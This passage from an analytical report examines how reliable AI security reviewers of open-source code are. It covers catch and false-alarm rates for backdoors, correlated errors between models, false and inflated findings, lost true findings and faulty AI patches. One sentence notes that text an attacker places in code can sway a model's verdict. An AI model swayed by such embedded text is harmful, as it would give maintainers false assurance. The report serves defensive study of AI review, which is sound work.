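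The number of findings should fall once projects have fixed their old bugs and reviewers only have to look at changes. This may take a while, judging by curl, where new tools kept finding more bugs. Three runs that explore different problems will also produce more findings to check than one.

The $10 assumption doesn't hold for very large projects. The 1.8 million input tokens in the Sashiko example would cost about $3.60 at an assumed price of $2 per million. The busiest period for adding work to the kernel brought in 19,671 commits, so reading each one once would cost roughly $70,000. The total would be lower where providers charge less for text that a model reads repeatedly, as they often do, but higher because authors post many patches more than once. Google can afford this for one project, but few smaller sponsors could afford it for many.

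The total for 1,000 ordinary packages is more manageable, at $2.6 million a year, or about half of what Microsoft and Google gave to start Alpha-Omega. Hiring 17 people who can judge findings in 1,000 unfamiliar codebases would be harder than raising the money, and the formula leaves out the time maintainers need to fix confirmed findings. Gushchin and Brewer (2026) write in *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system* that review has always limited the speed of large open-source projects more than writing code has. AI review moves part of that limit to the people who check its findings.

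The review in the last row of the table takes much less work because it ignores ordinary bugs. At the 4% false alarm rate found in several tests with planted code, 6,000 releases would produce 240 false alarms a year, and one person could spend a full day on each. Real backdoors would add very few alarms. However, this person could not promise that the other releases were clean, because in the test on compiled updates, a reviewer with about that false alarm rate missed more than a third of the infected updates.

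## How AI audit reports go wrong and how far to trust them

An AI reviewer either flags a release or reports nothing wrong with it. How far to trust either result depends on the reviewer's error rates and on how rare backdoors are.

### What an alarm and a clean report are worth

Nobody knows how many releases have backdoors, but suppose one in 10,000 does. Suppose also that the reviewer matches the fuzzing tool Lily, which caught 83% of releases with planted backdoors and wrongly flagged 4.3% of safe releases.

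If one of 10,000 releases contained a backdoor, such a reviewer would have an 83% chance of flagging it and would also flag about 430 harmless releases. About one in 520 alarms would therefore be real.

The same rates give the value of a clean report. The chance of one is 17% for a backdoored release and 95.7% for a harmless release, so a clean report divides the odds of a backdoor by 5.6 (95.7 / 17). The odds fall from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 56,000. Other starting rates give very different answers:

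| Releases with a backdoor | Alarms that are real | Releases with a clean report that still have a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 560 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 53 | 1 in 5,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 520 | 1 in 56,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 5,200 | 1 in 560,000 |

A figure like 1 in 56,000 is reassuring mainly because backdoors were already assumed to be rare. The clean report lowers the probability only by a factor of 5.6.

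That factor is uncertain, because the 83% comes from backdoors that a fuzzer has some chance of triggering. If half of all real backdoors needed a secret key, as the one in xz did, Lily would catch only about 41% of them, and a clean report would lower the odds of a backdoor only from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 16,000. Kokkonis and colleagues describe Lily as a best-effort defence with no hard guarantees, meant to make attacks require more resources.

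The false alarm rate is even less certain, because nearly all of Lily's false alarms came from two libsndfile releases. Without those two, the rate would be about 0.3%, and about one alarm in 39 would be real.

Even at the pessimistic figure, the alarms would be useful, because one person could just about check all those from 1,000 critical packages. That effort is small compared with the damage the xz backdoor could have done. Staying alert through hundreds of harmless alarms in a row would be harder.

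### Whether a second reviewer finds what the first missed

In the test on compiled updates, GPT-5 mini missed 36% of the planted malware. Two reviewers that each miss 36% will together miss 13% (0.36 × 0.36) if their errors are unrelated, but still 36% if they have exactly the same blind spots. For cases in between, the share that both miss is

m² + r × m × (1 − m)

where m is the share each one misses and r is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With r at 0.5, the two would miss about 24%. A second reviewer also adds false alarms. Two reviewers that each wrongly flag 4% of releases could flag up to 8% between them.

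The best data on r come from ordinary flaws, not backdoors. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, had 24 combinations of model and agent software each search about 150 files of an open-source program twice. The program passes requests to AI services. The flaws weren't public at the time, so the models could not have memorized reports of them. After further review, and working demonstrations of the newly found flaws, the total was 265 distinct vulnerabilities. The best model, GLM-5.3, found 160 of the 265 (60%) across its two runs, and 38 of the 265 (14%) were each found by only one model.

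The published counts also show that two runs of the same model missed many of the same vulnerabilities. GLM-5.3 found 127 vulnerabilities in its first run and 115 in its second, with 82 in both. Together, the two runs missed 40% of the 265, whereas runs with unrelated errors would have missed 29%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures are 55% and 41%. These results correspond to a correlation between runs (r) of about 0.4 for GLM-5.3 and 0.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If runs on planted code were equally correlated, a second run would cut the 36% miss rate to between 22% and 27%. The true correlation is probably higher, because the 265 exclude any flaws that every model missed.

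Different models can overlap much less in the issues they report. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the security company Echo ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 on three widely used open-source projects. After Echo removed duplicates and false positives, 121 possible issues remained. Of these, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two, and one by all three.

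This is a strong case for using several models, but it also means that each model missed a great deal. The counts closely match what we would expect if the three models searched independently and each found about one in six of roughly 290 issues. If so, the three together missed more than half. This rough estimate would be too high if many of the 121 were false claims, which models are less likely to share, and too low if some issues are much harder to find than others.

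A third study suggests that AI audits can miss some flaws no matter how many times they are run. For *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) scanned ten small JavaScript programs five times with each of five Claude set-ups. They work for Snyk, a security company, and used the 44 findings of Snyk's own scanner as the reference. Claude Opus 4.6 on its medium setting found the same 25 of these in every run, so the last four runs found none of the other 19. In the largest program, the same model on its high setting missed every case of one common type of flaw in all five runs.

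Program size probably explains why these studies' results differ. In a large program, each run explores a different part, so another run finds more problems. A model can read all of a small program, so the problems it misses are mostly ones it read but didn't recognize.

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, at least on exam questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. This agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models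 it tested got wrong. If each model had been wrong half the time, independently of the others, there would almost certainly have been no such questions.

These were older models, tested on exam questions rather than code. But a reviewer can look straight at a backdoor disguised as ordinary code and fail to recognize it. For that kind of sabotage, a second model probably adds less than a full second reviewer would, though using one from another company is still better than rerunning the first model.

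### Claims that are confident and false

Agreement between runs doesn't prove a finding is correct either. One of Snyk's test programs contains a function that appears to send a query to a database but only prints the text and returns an empty list. All 25 model runs reported that an attacker could insert commands into the query, which is impossible because there is no database. In another program, all 25 runs reported the same type of flaw, but Snyk's scanner did not. Tal and colleagues think the models were probably right in that case.

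Unanimous reports were therefore wrong in one program and probably right in the other, and rerunning the models would not have shown which were wrong. Reports that appear in fewer runs deserve more suspicion. Of the 161 distinct reports that didn't match Snyk's list, 80 appeared in only one run out of five, while 134 of the 158 that did match appeared in all five.

AI audit reports often include false findings even after the model has rechecked them. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's study, 5.5% to 34.5% of the security reports that passed this recheck were wrong or could not be confirmed, depending on the model.

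Severity ratings are less reliable. Echo's models rated 45% of their findings high or critical, and only 26% kept that rating after validation. GLM-5.3 rated one issue "critical", Mythos rated it "high" and GPT-5.6 Sol classed it as "documented behaviour". The issue was in a package with over 350 million downloads a month, and testing showed it was a low-severity flaw.

Running the code is the best way to check a reported flaw. Echo automatically tried to demonstrate 55 findings rated high or critical, and confirmed 31 as high severity. A failed attempt doesn't prove that the flaw is absent.

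Text placed in the code can also sway a model's verdict, which matters most when the code's author may be an attacker.

### Models that reject their own correct findings

A common way to cut false reports is to have the model recheck its findings. Galea Curmi and Wilde measured the loss of real findings from this step. They had each model re-examine its own reports in a separate session and keep only those it judged real. They then reviewed the reports that 12 of the models had discarded.

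The models had explicitly rejected 1,232 reports, and 680 of these (55%) described real problems. But the models had often kept another report of the same problem. When each real problem is counted once per run, the models kept 3,979 and lost 455, or about 10%. The share lost ranged from 2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 23% for a version of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The instructions warned the models that they tend to report bugs that aren't there, which may have made some of them too strict.

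Losing a tenth of ordinary bugs may be acceptable if it makes the list shorter, but the same loss is harder to justify for backdoors, because a reviewer may get only one good chance to catch each one.

Using a different model for the second step should help, but only partly. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as a judge gives too much credit to less accurate models, especially those from the same company, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself. The network company Cloudflare has one set of agents try to disprove each finding, and then a fresh agent checks the remaining findings against the source code. GitHub has used AI only to triage alerts from a conventional scanner, and found about 30 real vulnerabilities that way. These designs sensibly separate finding flaws from checking them, but a count of confirmed flaws doesn't show how many real ones the checkers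 rejected.

### Fixes that treat the symptom

Many AI reviewers also propose patches, which somebody then has to review as new code. Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* cites a test by Mierczuk and colleagues in which, when a fix had to change several parts of a program, the models managed only 26% of the time to repair the flaw fully without changing what the program does. On average, 54% of the patches left the flaw open, added a new one, or both.

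Trail of Bits disputed this result. Some prompts had told the models to apply the wrong fix or not to test it, and the models had run on default settings instead of their highest. In its review, 86% of 3,067 patches blocked the attack that came with the task. Both sides accept that this measure is too generous, because a patch can block one attack and leave other routes open.

PatchBench, a separate test with 213 flaws in C and C++ programs, gives a figure between the two. AI agents wrote correct fixes about half the time, and the best agent managed 59%. Every agent failed on 67 of the flaws (31%). If their errors were unrelated, two agents that each failed half the time would both fail on only 25% of the flaws, so the agents must tend to fail on the same ones. Asking another agent to write or check a patch is therefore least useful for the hardest flaws.

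Human review is a safeguard against faulty AI patches, but Mierczuk and colleagues point out that anyone who understands a complex flaw well enough to judge a patch can often write a correct one. This is a reason to use AI patches mainly on simple flaws, where a fix changes a few neighbouring lines and a person can check it quickly.

### People who look less carefully

A reviewer who has read an AI report may check only the code it flags. Suppose a person working alone would catch half of all planted code, and a tool catches 64%. If the person still reads everything and their misses are independent of the tool's, together they catch 82%. If the person investigates only the tool's alarms, they catch 64% at most, so a reviewer who would have caught 70% alone does worse with the tool.

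It is hard to say how often this happens in security reviews, but it seems to happen in kernel development, where some patch authors added Sashiko's incorrect suggestions to their work. *Closing the Gap* (2024), a user study of an AI tool built into a code editor, found that developers disliked having to start scans themselves and preferred a tool that runs in the background and alerts them to problems. That is convenient, but the absence of an alert then works as a clean report on all the code the tool has checked, and developers can rely on it without ever deciding to trust the tool.

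The developers in that study found 75% of the tool's proposed fixes unsuitable to apply without changes. But a bad fix is easy to notice because it doesn't fit the surrounding code, while nothing draws attention to a missed backdoor.

Researchers could test how an AI report that lists no problems affects human reviewers by giving reviewers releases with planted backdoors, showing such a report to half of the reviewers, and comparing how many backdoors each group finds. Until researchers have measured this effect, it would be prudent for reviewers to write down their own view before they see the AI's.

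### What the OpenSSF guide recommends

In October 2026 OpenSSF (2026) released a free guide to finding and fixing vulnerabilities with AI. It concentrates on general principles because tools change quickly. Three pieces of its advice address the failures above:

- Separate finding from validating, because an agent that does both at once often dismisses real vulnerabilities.
- Run the AI more than once, and continue until repeated runs with several approaches stop finding anything useful.
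- Never merge an AI patch without automated tests and a review by a person.

The important part of the stopping rule in the second point is the guide's phrase "using multiple approaches", because someone who repeated one model until it found nothing new would stop too early. GLM-5.3's second run found 82 of the 127 vulnerabilities from its first, or 65%. If the runs were unrelated, the second run's 115 findings would also be about 65% of all the vulnerabilities, which would put the total near 178. With the other models' findings, the total was at least 265.

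The evidence for each remedy varies:

| Failure | Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One run misses flaws | Run the model again | Tested on accidental flaws. It helps, but the runs share many misses |
| One model has blind spots | Add models from other companies | Tested on accidental flaws. It helps more in large programs, and the size of the gain is uncertain |
| A model rejects real findings | Separate finding from validating | Partly tested. A separate session with the same model still lost about 10% |
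| A claim is false | Demonstrate the flaw by running the code | Tested. It works for flaws that somebody can trigger |
| A patch treats the symptom | Require tests | Tested. Tests alone let bad patches through |
| A patch treats the symptom | Require human review | Advice |
| People look less carefully | Have people record their view first | Advice |
| Users take a clean report as proof | Publish a detailed, signed record | Advice |

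None of the tests in the table used hidden backdoors. The study by Galea Curmi and Wilde also didn't compare separate validation with a single combined step, so it shows what separate validation costs but not how much it improves the results.

The guide also recommends turning every fixed vulnerability into a permanent test or scanning rule. Snyk's results give this some support. Its conventional scanner listed every instance of a repeated flaw, while the models often stopped after a few examples. Snyk sells that scanner, but the general point is sound because a fixed rule gives the same answer every time.

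### What a trustworthy review record contains

A user can only weigh a clean report by knowing what the reviewer did. A useful record would contain at least:

- the hash of every file examined, and of the earlier version if the reviewer read only the changes
- the model, its exact version and its settings, including the effort setting
- the prompt, and any written guidance the model received
- the number of runs, and which files the agent opened
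- every finding, including those that the reviewer rejected, with the reason
- the signer's name, and what that person checked by hand

The in-toto format, which build services already use for attestations, could carry all this as a new type of claim. A project that doesn't want to tell attackers what its reviewer looks for could publish a hash of the prompt immediately and the prompt itself later.

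For the findings, the record could use the scale that Galea Curmi and Wilde devised:

| Level | Evidence for the finding |
|---|---|
| 0 | A model reported it |
| 1 | The same model rechecked it and still considered it real |
| 2 | A different model reviewed it and did not refute it |
| 3 | A working demonstration reproduces it |
| 4 | The demonstration works on the flawed code and fails on the patched code |
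| 5 | The maintainer confirmed it, or it has an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities |

A maintainer with little time could reasonably ask for level 3 or above before looking at a report. A possible backdoor is an exception, because triggering it may require a key that only the attacker has, so the maintainer might never get a demonstration.

No such scale exists for a clean report, which is harder to check. Unlike a reproducible build, an AI review usually gives a different result when repeated. An outsider can therefore confirm a particular flaw but can't confirm that there are none, even if the report is signed.

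The reviewer's record on known cases is better evidence. An organisation could add releases with harmless planted backdoors to the reviewer's queue without identifying them, then publish the share that the reviewer catches. With 100 planted releases, a result of 83% would be accurate to within about seven percentage points. The ordinary releases in the same queue would provide the false alarm rate. Users could then put measured rates into the calculation at the start of this section, leaving the starting rate of backdoors as the main unknown. The planted code would have to vary, with some of it looking like an ordinary mistake, or the published catch rate would again be too high.
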